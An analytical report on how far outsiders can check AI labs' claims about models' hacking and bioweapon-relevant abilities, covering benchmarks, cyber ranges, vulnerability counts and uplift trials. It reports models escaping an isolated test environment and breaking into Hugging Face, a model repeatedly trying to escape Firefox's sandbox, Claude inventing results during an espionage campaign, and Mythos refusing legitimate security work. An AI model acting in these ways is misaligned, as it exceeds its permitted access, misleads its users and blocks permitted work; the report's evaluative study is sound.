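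Contamination could explain some of the drop. The original flaws date from 2024 onward, and the training data of a 2026 model could include bug reports or working exploits for some of them. Lee and Brumley acknowledge this possibility, though their set also includes flaws with no public exploit or bug report.

The new flaws may also be harder to exploit. Epoch AI says the original 41 were all known or strongly suspected to let an attacker run code. OpenAI says only that its 20 are high-severity. If some of them can't be used to run code, even a perfect model would score below 100%.

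The two scores may not measure the same thing either. ExploitBench's public leaderboard averages a model's progress over all 16 steps, while OpenAI discusses how often the model reached the last step, running its own code, on its private version. A model that does this 39% of the time would probably score higher on the leaderboard's measure, because it would get credit for partial progress. With only 20 flaws, a 39% success rate also has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

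The 39% figure is a better guide than the 100% to how Astra handles newly disclosed flaws, but the difference between them doesn't measure how much the model had memorized. To measure memorization, a tester could compare models that finished training before and after a particular flaw became public. Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's version of ExploitBench because OpenAI's announcement doesn't identify the 20 flaws, but the benchmark's code is open, so they could build their own version from recent flaws.

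Memorization also can't explain everything that Astra did. During the private test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI tried to settle the argument about Mythos Preview by combining about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. Few models have taken all of them, so a simple average would be misleading. Epoch AI's general method instead estimates an ability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, using a curve of the form

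expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *s* controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. The curve is almost flat near 100%, so a benchmark that every strong model nearly completes can't separate them. Results from harder benchmarks such as ExploitGym then carry most of the information.

On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but even the low end for Mythos Preview is clearly ahead of the trend.

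Much of the evidence that the index combines comes from the labs. Epoch AI took the results for three benchmarks from OpenAI's system cards, and the results for a fourth, on flaws in Ethereum contracts, from Anthropic. For another benchmark, which Irregular built, Epoch AI used numbers that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published, and Irregular confirmed that the numbers were comparable. Epoch AI read AISI's scores and some others off published charts. One chart came from the security company XBOW, and Epoch AI couldn't confirm further details about that test.

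Epoch AI reports that much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sources: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's test on Ethereum contracts. Anthropic produced the Mythos Preview results for ExploitGym and the Ethereum test. Recalculating the index using only outsiders' scores would be a useful check. Given the ExploitBench results, the lead would probably remain, but the interval would be wider.

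### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's claim that Astra had reached its Critical threshold received two substantial outside tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the first, which Irregular carried out with OpenAI. The main set of challenges, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 34.

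| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels aren't very reliable. But Astra's improvement over Sol is large, and Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. It succeeded in 59% of attempts at multi-stage attacks, compared with 27% for Sol. It did about as well as Sol at evading detection (52% against 51%).

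Irregular doesn't report token budgets or the number of attempts per challenge, so readers can't tell how close Astra came to its limit. It says it saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. In one case, Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the sandbox that normally contains such attacks.

OpenAI had reported stronger results from its own expert-led tests, in which Astra escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Both accounts could be true, because the targets, budgets and amount of expert help may have differed. But Irregular's tests didn't confirm the strongest part of OpenAI's claim.

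### Zero Energy

AISI's second generation of ranges came closer to testing it. One of them, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does secret research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for models to find. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

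AISI gave the models a goal and administrative control of the company's research systems, but did not tell them how to reach the goal. The tests ran with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed attempts | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |

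GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, so it is reliable at this task. The fastest attempt took just over five hours and cost about $50. At the median price, all 12 attempts would have cost about $2,000. The five months of building must have cost far more, so most outsiders could not afford this kind of test even if a lab gave them the model.

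*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limitations AISI disclosed. Zero Energy had automatic security software on its machines, but no security team watching for intruders. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

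AISI had also misconfigured the router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. This removed part of the attack that AISI had meant to test. The rest was still hard enough that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but nobody knows how often the Astra models would have succeeded if the router had been set up correctly.

### How far the tests support "Critical"

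A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Irregular's results partly support the first condition. Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in real products, but not in fully hardened ones. The claim that it can do this in many hardened systems still depends mainly on OpenAI's own tests.

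Zero Energy provides better support for the second. The models received only a goal, and AISI says they ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI says the results support OpenAI's rating. The main doubts are whether a network without a security team counts as hardened, and whether an attack that skipped the outer machines counts as start to finish. A test on one network also can't show how the models would do against others.

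On balance, the rating looks justified. OpenAI needs to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards, and it would be reckless to wait until the model had broken into a fully defended company. The tests don't show that Astra could do this reliably. They also don't show that only OpenAI's models can solve Zero Energy, because AISI hasn't yet reported results for other labs' models.

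AISI published its results three months after OpenAI announced the rating and nearly three months after Astra's release. The results came too late to inform the decision to release Astra, though they could inform later decisions.

### Kimi K3, a model that anyone can retest

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well behind the best American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and did not reach the last step on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. That is still slightly better than Opus 4.6's result in AISI's April report.

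The institutes called these results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone. The model's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the model's parameters. The test is also public, so the ExploitBench result is unusually easy to check. A skeptic who thinks the institutes used a poor scaffold can build a better one and rerun the test without Moonshot's permission. But checking AISI's first results for Mythos Preview would require Anthropic to provide a checkpoint it never released.

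But a retest wouldn't be cheap. Forkast (2026) puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Most academics would have to rent this hardware or pay a company that hosts the model. Smaller open-weight models are much cheaper to test. An attempt at The Last Ones with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost AISI $1.19, according to The Decoder.

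### Who can check the checkers

AISI and Irregular keep most of their tasks private so that labs can't train on them. The newest models quickly master public tests anyway. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a security entrepreneur whose agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. But outsiders who can't see the private tasks can't judge whether they are realistic or whether the grading works.

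AISI itself found and reported the router error in Zero Energy. A reader who saw only the success rates and costs would have had no way to discover it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that, in testing, one model saved time and money by using the progress that a different model had already made on the same target. RAND presents this as a risk in real attacks, but it is also a possible source of error in evaluations, because a tester who doesn't fully reset a range between models could overrate the second one.

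Evaluators also depend on the labs. Irregular worked with OpenAI on its assessment and thanked the company in the write-up, without saying whether OpenAI paid. AISI, a government body, doesn't need the labs' business, but it needs them to provide unreleased models and turn off safeguards. An evaluator in either position might hesitate to publish something a lab would dislike.

Outside testers and AI labs can also have reasons to overstate danger. Public worry about AI attacks benefits companies that sell security testing and helps government institutes defend their budgets. OpenAI wanted to show that Astra's Critical rating was justified, so a finding of high capability suited it. Irregular's statement that Astra had not beaten fully hardened targets is more credible because it helped neither company.

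Checks by different evaluators can make up for some of this. In the institutes' tests on ExploitBench, for example, leading models reached the last step on about 20 flaws, close to the 18 that Lee and Brumley had reported for Mythos Preview. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is less useful as a check, because two institutes running one test together can make the same mistake. A better check would be for CAISI to run Zero Energy separately, with its own scaffold and without the router error.

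Government secrecy could make outside checks harder. Constantin reports that US agencies had until August 1, 2026, to set up a classified process for testing frontier models. It could use realistic targets too sensitive to publish, but academics and journalists might learn only the conclusion.

Evaluators could still publish tests they no longer need. By August, four released closed models and Kimi K3 had completed AISI's range The Last Ones, so it is becoming less useful for comparing the best models. If AISI released the range and its logs, outsiders could check the grading behind AISI's most widely cited results. Labs could then train on the range, but they would gain little from a high score on a test AISI had already replaced.

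## Evidence from real software and real attacks

Field evidence comes from software that people rely on and from attacks on organizations that had not agreed to be tested, rather than from tests on simulated networks. It can show whether a model finds flaws that skilled people have missed for years and whether its attacks get past real defenses.

Evidence from real software and real attacks rarely shows how much of a result is due to the model. In a benchmark, a tester can swap one model for another and keep everything else the same. But a company that gets access to a new model often builds a better scaffold, receives free credits and puts more staff on the work within the same few weeks. Companies also have more reason to report successes than failures, so readers seldom learn how many attempts a success took.

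### One flaw in curl

The best-known skeptical account of Mythos Preview is *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl. Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to the model through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed the contract but never received access, and someone with access scanned curl for him.

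The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed with one and rated it low severity. Three of the others were false positives about behavior that curl's documentation already describes, and the fourth was an ordinary bug, not a vulnerability. Epoch AI counts all four as false positives, which is slightly too harsh. The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing", though he thinks AI tools in general find far more flaws than older code analyzers do.

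Curl was a hard test because so many people and tools had already searched it. In the previous eight to ten months, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 fixes, probably including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities. A tool's score depends heavily on whether other tools have already searched the same code. Suppose a program has 90 easy flaws and 10 hard ones. An older tool finds all the easy flaws, and a newer one can find those plus half the hard ones. The newer tool would find 95 flaws if it went first, but only five if it went after developers had fixed the 90 easy ones. The older tool's score would then be 18 times higher, even though the newer tool is better.

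Few projects get as much scrutiny as curl, so we can't infer from a low yield there what Mythos Preview would find in an ordinary company's code. Curl is a better test of whether the model can find what other AI tools have missed.

Curl still had many flaws left to find. Its June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old (Paganini, 2026, *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*). Stenberg had scheduled the Mythos flaw for the same release, so the scan apparently missed most of the others. AISLE, which found six of the 18, says Stenberg's post about Mythos prompted the wave of searching. In October, Stenberg announced another 22 vulnerabilities, including one of high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

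Epoch AI suggested in June that earlier tools seemed to have already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could find. The later discoveries show that there was more to find, but not whether Mythos Preview could have found it. The scan's result is fair as a description of one scan, but it is weak evidence about the model's limits because the effort seems much smaller than Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD. Copies of the model read files in parallel and rechecked each suspected flaw against the source code, and Stenberg's post doesn't give a token budget.

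Anthropic scanned curl again in November through a free service for open-source projects. Stenberg describes the outcome in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and notes that Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the service uses.

| Curl team's verdict | Mythos Preview scan, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 4 |
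| Total reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

The confirmation rate fell from 20% to 11%, but curl had raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability in between. Most of the November findings pointed to real mistakes in the code, and the scanner's main error was labeling them as security problems.

### What Mozilla and Cloudflare found

The organizations that used Mythos Preview on their own code were more impressed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the model found 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Including bugs fixed in other releases, Mythos Preview found about 308 of the 423, or nearly three-quarters.

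Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that an earlier search with Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. The twelvefold increase from 22 to 271 can't be credited to Mythos Preview alone, because Mozilla built its own scaffold only after Anthropic sent it a first batch of bugs in February, then improved it and ran it on many machines at once. Mozilla credits both the better models and the better scaffold, and doesn't try to divide the credit between them.

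Mozilla rates a bug by the kind of crash it causes and generally doesn't build an exploit to see whether an attacker could use it, so the 180 high-severity bugs shouldn't be counted as 180 ways to break into Firefox. An attacker would usually need to combine several bugs to get through the browser's layers of defense. In its logs, Mozilla also found many failed attempts by the model to escape the sandbox by a route that an earlier design change had closed, and tests that turn defenses off can't provide this kind of evidence.

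Outsiders can partly check Mozilla's numbers. Its public advisories list 316 internally found bugs for Firefox 150, but don't identify which ones Mythos Preview found. Mozilla also published 12 detailed bug reports months earlier than it normally would, including one on a 20-year-old flaw. Those reports show that the model can find subtle bugs, but Mozilla chose them for variety, so we can't use them to judge how good the typical finding was.

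Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, came closer to a controlled comparison. Its *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes running Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Other leading models in the same scaffold found "a fair number" of the same bugs, but they usually stopped after describing a bug, while Mythos Preview could combine several minor ones into a working attack. That fits the benchmark evidence that Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in exploit development. Cloudflare gives no counts for the other models, so we can't calculate the gap.

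Cloudflare also saw fewer vague findings from Mythos Preview and spent less time deciding what to fix, partly because the model could back up a finding with a working demonstration. But the model sometimes refused legitimate security work, then agreed to the same work after an unrelated change to the project's environment.

Epoch AI collected other favorable reports. Palo Alto Networks said leading models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Amazon's cloud business said Mythos Preview helped it strengthen some of its best-tested code. Epoch AI points out that these partners aren't neutral because they received free credits. But they were examining their own software and had to spend staff time on every bug they accepted, so they had little reason to accept false ones.

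Anthropic's total for the whole project, more than ten thousand serious flaws, is harder to check. Anthropic separately reported Cloudflare's share, about 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were serious. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has since published a ledger of findings. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, examined it five months into the project and calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached the software's maintainers. Slow human review plausibly explains this, given how long curl's team spent on five findings, but it means that maintainers have not assessed about 90% of the findings.

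### Counting vulnerabilities at 21 organizations

Researchers can look for the model's effect in public records without relying on partners' accounts. When an organization confirms a vulnerability, it usually publishes an entry in a shared catalog called CVE. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity entries from 21 large software makers and open-source projects, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. In June, it was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement.

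Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives monthly figures for every organization that publishes such entries. The table compares the combined number of high and critical entries with the 2025 average of 1,634 per month.

| Month | High and critical entries | Change from 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 1,905 | +17% |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | +79% |
| April 2026 | 2,561 | +57% |
| May 2026 | 3,247 | +99% |
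| August 2026 | 7,045 | +331% |
| November 2026 | 7,995 | +389% |

The rise began before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and the March figure was higher than April's. Epoch AI suggests that early use of the model may have contributed, but public models probably did too. Mozilla's fixes had already more than doubled in February and March, when it was using Opus 4.6. Stenberg says the surge in good AI-assisted reports to curl began around March, two months before the Mythos scan.

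In April and May, the 21 organizations saw a much larger rise than the full catalog did. Some of them were Glasswing partners, so the larger rise might reflect their access to Mythos Preview. It might equally reflect their free credits, or large companies' ability to put more people on the job. By November, the whole catalog had risen far above its 2025 level, but many more people also had access to strong models by then, and many more had started looking.

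The counts also depend on how people keep records. Flaws are dated by when organizations publish them, not when they discover them. Mozilla put all 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150 into three catalog entries, so the largest success any partner reported adds only three to the counts. Linux began issuing its own entries in 2024 and soon added thousands for old fixes. Curl's maintainers, worn out by more than one report a day, stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. The overall rise is too large for these practices to explain, but they make small differences between months hard to interpret.

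### Separating the model from the money

Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI started a similar program in May. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost roughly $20,000, so $100 million would pay for about 5,000 such searches. With the same budget, an older model would also have found many flaws.

We can write the number of flaws found as

flaws found = spending × flaws found per dollar

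In May the 21 organizations published 3.62 times as many serious flaws as in an average month of 2025. Nobody has published what these organizations spent each month, so we can't tell whether the yield per dollar rose or fell. It would have risen by a factor of 1.8 if spending on the search had doubled, but fallen by 28% if spending had gone up fivefold. Even a fall wouldn't prove that the new model was worse, because each further flaw in the same code tends to cost more to find.

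An experiment with four groups could separate the two effects:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | A | B |
| Mythos Preview | C | D |

The difference between A and B shows how much extra spending helps the older model, and the difference between A and C shows how much the new model improves results at the same cost. If the gain from C to D is larger than the gain from A to B, the new model also benefits more from extra spending. All four groups would have to search the same unpatched version of the code, with a scaffold that suits both models. The reviewers shouldn't know which model produced a finding, and they should record how long each one takes to check.

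With budgets of $2,000 and $20,000, one round would cost $44,000 in model fees. Several rounds on different projects would be better, since luck affects the results. Review would also take a lot of skilled labor. Mozilla is well placed to do this because, by its own account, switching models in its pipeline is trivial.

In the closest existing comparison, Anthropic gave several models the same private set of open-source programs to search. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview made 76.7% of the programs crash, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. This improvement is real but much smaller than the rise in the public counts, which suggests that extra effort explains much of that rise. However, crashes are the easiest kind of success in this test, so the gap between the models could be wider for serious flaws.

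### The 2025 espionage report

A lab can also claim that someone has already used its model in an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation that targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own.

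To support the percentage, Anthropic cited the operation's pace, request volume and pattern of activity. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analyzing stolen material instead of explaining things to a person. But a fast request rate shows only that a person wasn't typing each request, and an ordinary script can be just as fast.

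Anthropic also did not explain what the percentage measures. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the person's share of the time could range from under 1% to 14%. People also chose the targets, approved the move to an actual attack and decided what to steal. Their share of the important decisions was therefore much larger than their share of the time. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so any work the attackers did elsewhere would lower Claude's true share.

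Anthropic also published facts that weaken its account. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, including credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims. A company that only wanted to make its model look powerful would probably have left this out.

Security researchers mainly objected that they couldn't check any of Anthropic's claims. Reports on hacking campaigns normally include indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, which other organizations can look for in their own records. The Stack quoted researchers who complained that the company had given none. One of them, who goes by djnn, also wanted to know which tools the attackers had used, what they had taken, and how a response team could recognize an AI agent on its network. Anthropic's report named neither the tools nor the victims.

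The Stack contrasted this with an October report by the security company Volexity, which also described suspected Chinese hackers using AI but included technical indicators. Volexity conceded that no single piece of evidence could prove the hackers had used a language model, and based its judgment on the evidence as a whole. The Stack's article doesn't include a reply from Anthropic. In the original report, Anthropic said it had notified affected organizations and shared information with the authorities and industry partners, so some people may have received the missing details privately.

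Academics quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed about the autonomy claim. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, thought the attacks were trivial but found it alarming that the AI largely directed them. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure and thought existing automation could have been similarly efficient. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of trying to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta had released open-weight models, so LeCun wasn't neutral either.

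The campaign probably happened much as Anthropic described it. Indicators of compromise would have helped outsiders confirm the intrusions, but not the 80 to 90% figure. To check that figure, an outsider would need to read the attackers' exchanges with Claude.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym with some safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face in search of material that would help them with the test. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

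| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's models compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected |
| July 19 | An alert on OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation there |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find a match |
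| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face, the victim, reported the incident five days before OpenAI did, and before OpenAI knew that it was involved. OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among files its models had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account the models had used for storage. The two companies had gathered these records separately. We know about the match from OpenAI, but Hugging Face could publicly contradict OpenAI if it were wrong.

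Other organizations also have part of the evidence. JFrog, which makes the software that the models exploited to get out, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, although it was working on OpenAI's behalf. METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research examined the models' behavior and arranged to publish their own report.

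Hugging Face's records can show what happened on its systems, but not which model was responsible or what its instructions were. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. This attribution is based on OpenAI's logs, and outsiders can't rerun the unreleased model because they don't have access to it. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), in *The National*, reported calls for more transparency two days after the announcement. The FBI declined to comment.

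Even so, this is much stronger evidence of autonomous hacking than the 2025 report. No human attacker directed the models, so there is no need to estimate how much of the work a person did. The target was a real company with working defenses. The incident doesn't show how often models would succeed, or what customers could do with the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which has more safeguards.

It also suggests that skill in tests carries over to real systems. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks and expert assessments gave good reason to think leading models could carry out such an attack. Epoch AI argued this after the event, when it is easier to see which evidence mattered, but the test results it relies on were public beforehand.

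### Records that the lab doesn't control

A claimed event can be checked when a second party has records of it that were collected without the lab's help, and is free to disagree with the lab. Hugging Face met these conditions, and so did curl's maintainers when they rejected four of the five findings. The victims of the 2025 campaign may have had equally good records, but nobody could ask them without knowing who they were.

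Victims often have good reasons to stay anonymous. Instead of naming them, a lab could ask a national cybersecurity agency or a company that investigates break-ins to confirm the dates and the number of victims, with the confirmation published under that organization's name. The lab could also give defenders the technical indicators privately, which would cost it very little.

Checking how much of an attack the model carried out by itself would take only somewhat more work. An outside reviewer could draw 200 of the attackers' actions at random from the lab's logs and judge whether a person or the model had initiated each one. If the model had initiated 85% of them, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, which is precise enough to tell "80 to 90%" from 50%. One analyst could probably do the review in a week or two.

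## Biology: question sets and trials with people

Bug reports and break-ins give outsiders some real-world evidence about hacking claims. Biology has almost no such evidence because biological attacks are very rare, so labs and outsiders rely on two kinds of test. A question set tests a model's knowledge with exam-style questions, and a program usually marks the answers. An uplift trial measures how much better people do with AI than without it. Researchers give some participants AI and the internet, give others only the internet, and compare the results.

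Question sets and trials with people can both be expensive to create. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, who helped run the largest laboratory trial so far, put its cost at $1.9 million. He also gave costs for two well-known question sets: $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

The main difference between question sets and trials is the cost of repeating them. WMDP, another question set, has 1,273 biology questions. If a model writes 2,000 tokens per question, one pass takes about 2.5 million tokens, which would cost about $190 even at Opus 4.1's price of $75 per million. To repeat a trial, researchers have to recruit new people, because the original participants are no longer novices, and supervise them for weeks.

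### Epoch AI's review of eight labs

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, Epoch AI, 2025) examined what eight labs had published about their biological tests by June 2025.

| Lab | Published biological tests of its latest models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ten, with the most detail |
| OpenAI | Four |
| Google DeepMind | Five, mostly multiple-choice |
| Meta | Said it had run tests, with almost no detail |
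| xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | No information on whether they had run any |

Question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The labs most often used VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP, all of which have public descriptions with example questions. LAB-Bench itself is public, but the answers to VCT are not, so an outsider would need help from VCT's makers at SecureBio to rerun it.

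In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on these question sets. By mid-2025, they scored clearly above experts on most sets and close to the maximum on many. VCT, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories, remained difficult for longer. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Anthropic called VCT saturated because models had passed the experts. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, since 43.8% is far from a perfect score. Researchers could still use VCT to compare models with each other, but no longer to show that models were below expert level.

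That matters because a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer basic questions probably can't help much with a weapon, but one that answers them all might still be little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Ho and Berg concluded that the labs' tests didn't provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but didn't rule it out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

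Even with a public question set, an outsider needs to know the question format. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time on a question with four options and one right answer. If the task is to select every true statement, guessing succeeds once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. Ho and Berg note that models did worse on VCT in the second format, so two testers using different formats could get different scores from the same model and the same questions.

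Private tests are much harder to assess. Labs often left out how hard they had tried to elicit the model's abilities and who had done the testing. Ho and Berg accept that some details are too dangerous to publish, but they don't accept that this explains all the omissions. STREAM, a reporting standard for biological tests, is meant to prevent such omissions. Readers also rarely learn how one lab's model would do on another lab's private test, so they can't use those tests to compare models.

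Labs have kept adding private tests as the public ones become less useful. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. As with private hacking tests, outsiders can't rerun it.

### RAND and OpenAI in January 2024

The early uplift studies tested whether AI helped people with planning, not with laboratory work. For the RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers in four fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

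Teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to work. But 12 teams is a small sample. The 95% interval for the effect, calculated from the published team scores, runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. The internet-only teams averaged 3.5, so the study couldn't rule out that a chatbot improves scores by more than a fifth.

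One of the chatbots also refused many questions, so its users went back to search engines. Three extra teams with different backgrounds showed how much the choice of people mattered. A team skilled at getting around safeguards scored highest of all 15, though fewer experts judged its plan, and Mouton and colleagues attributed its success mainly to careful reading. The other two, which had little experience of biology or AI, came last and third from last.

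Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to the conclusion that chatbots do not increase the risk of a biological attack, noting that RAND had tested only planning. The objection seems right, and RAND's small sample is another reason for caution.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had more participants: 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well. Participants completed five written tasks covering different stages of making a biological threat, in sessions of up to five hours. Outside experts scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

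| Average gain with GPT-4 (points out of 10) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. The experts seem to have gained more than the students, but they had a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The students had the standard version and spent some time trying to get around its safeguards. The study therefore can't show whether expertise or the unrestricted model explains the apparent difference.

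### Did OpenAI's statistics hide an effect?

A footnote in OpenAI's study started an argument. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one of them is to look significant by luck. With *k* independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

which is 92% for 50 tests. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI had tested five measures on five tasks in two groups. If it counted all 50 combinations, a result needed a *p*-value below 0.001 to be significant. The footnote conceded that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy.

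Marcus argued that total accuracy was the obvious thing to test. The correction is meant for researchers who search through many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, and OpenAI clearly hypothesized that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He also complained that OpenAI hadn't reported the *p*-value.

Marcus could go further because OpenAI had published how many people in each group scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it. Experts with GPT-4 also did better on all five tasks, which Marcus compared to five coin flips all landing heads, a 1-in-32 chance.

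Those two arguments are weaker than the first. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided *p*-value of 0.17 for four successes against one, so that gap could easily be luck. The results on the five tasks also aren't independent. The same 50 experts did all of them, so a few unusually able people in the GPT-4 group could have put it ahead on every task.

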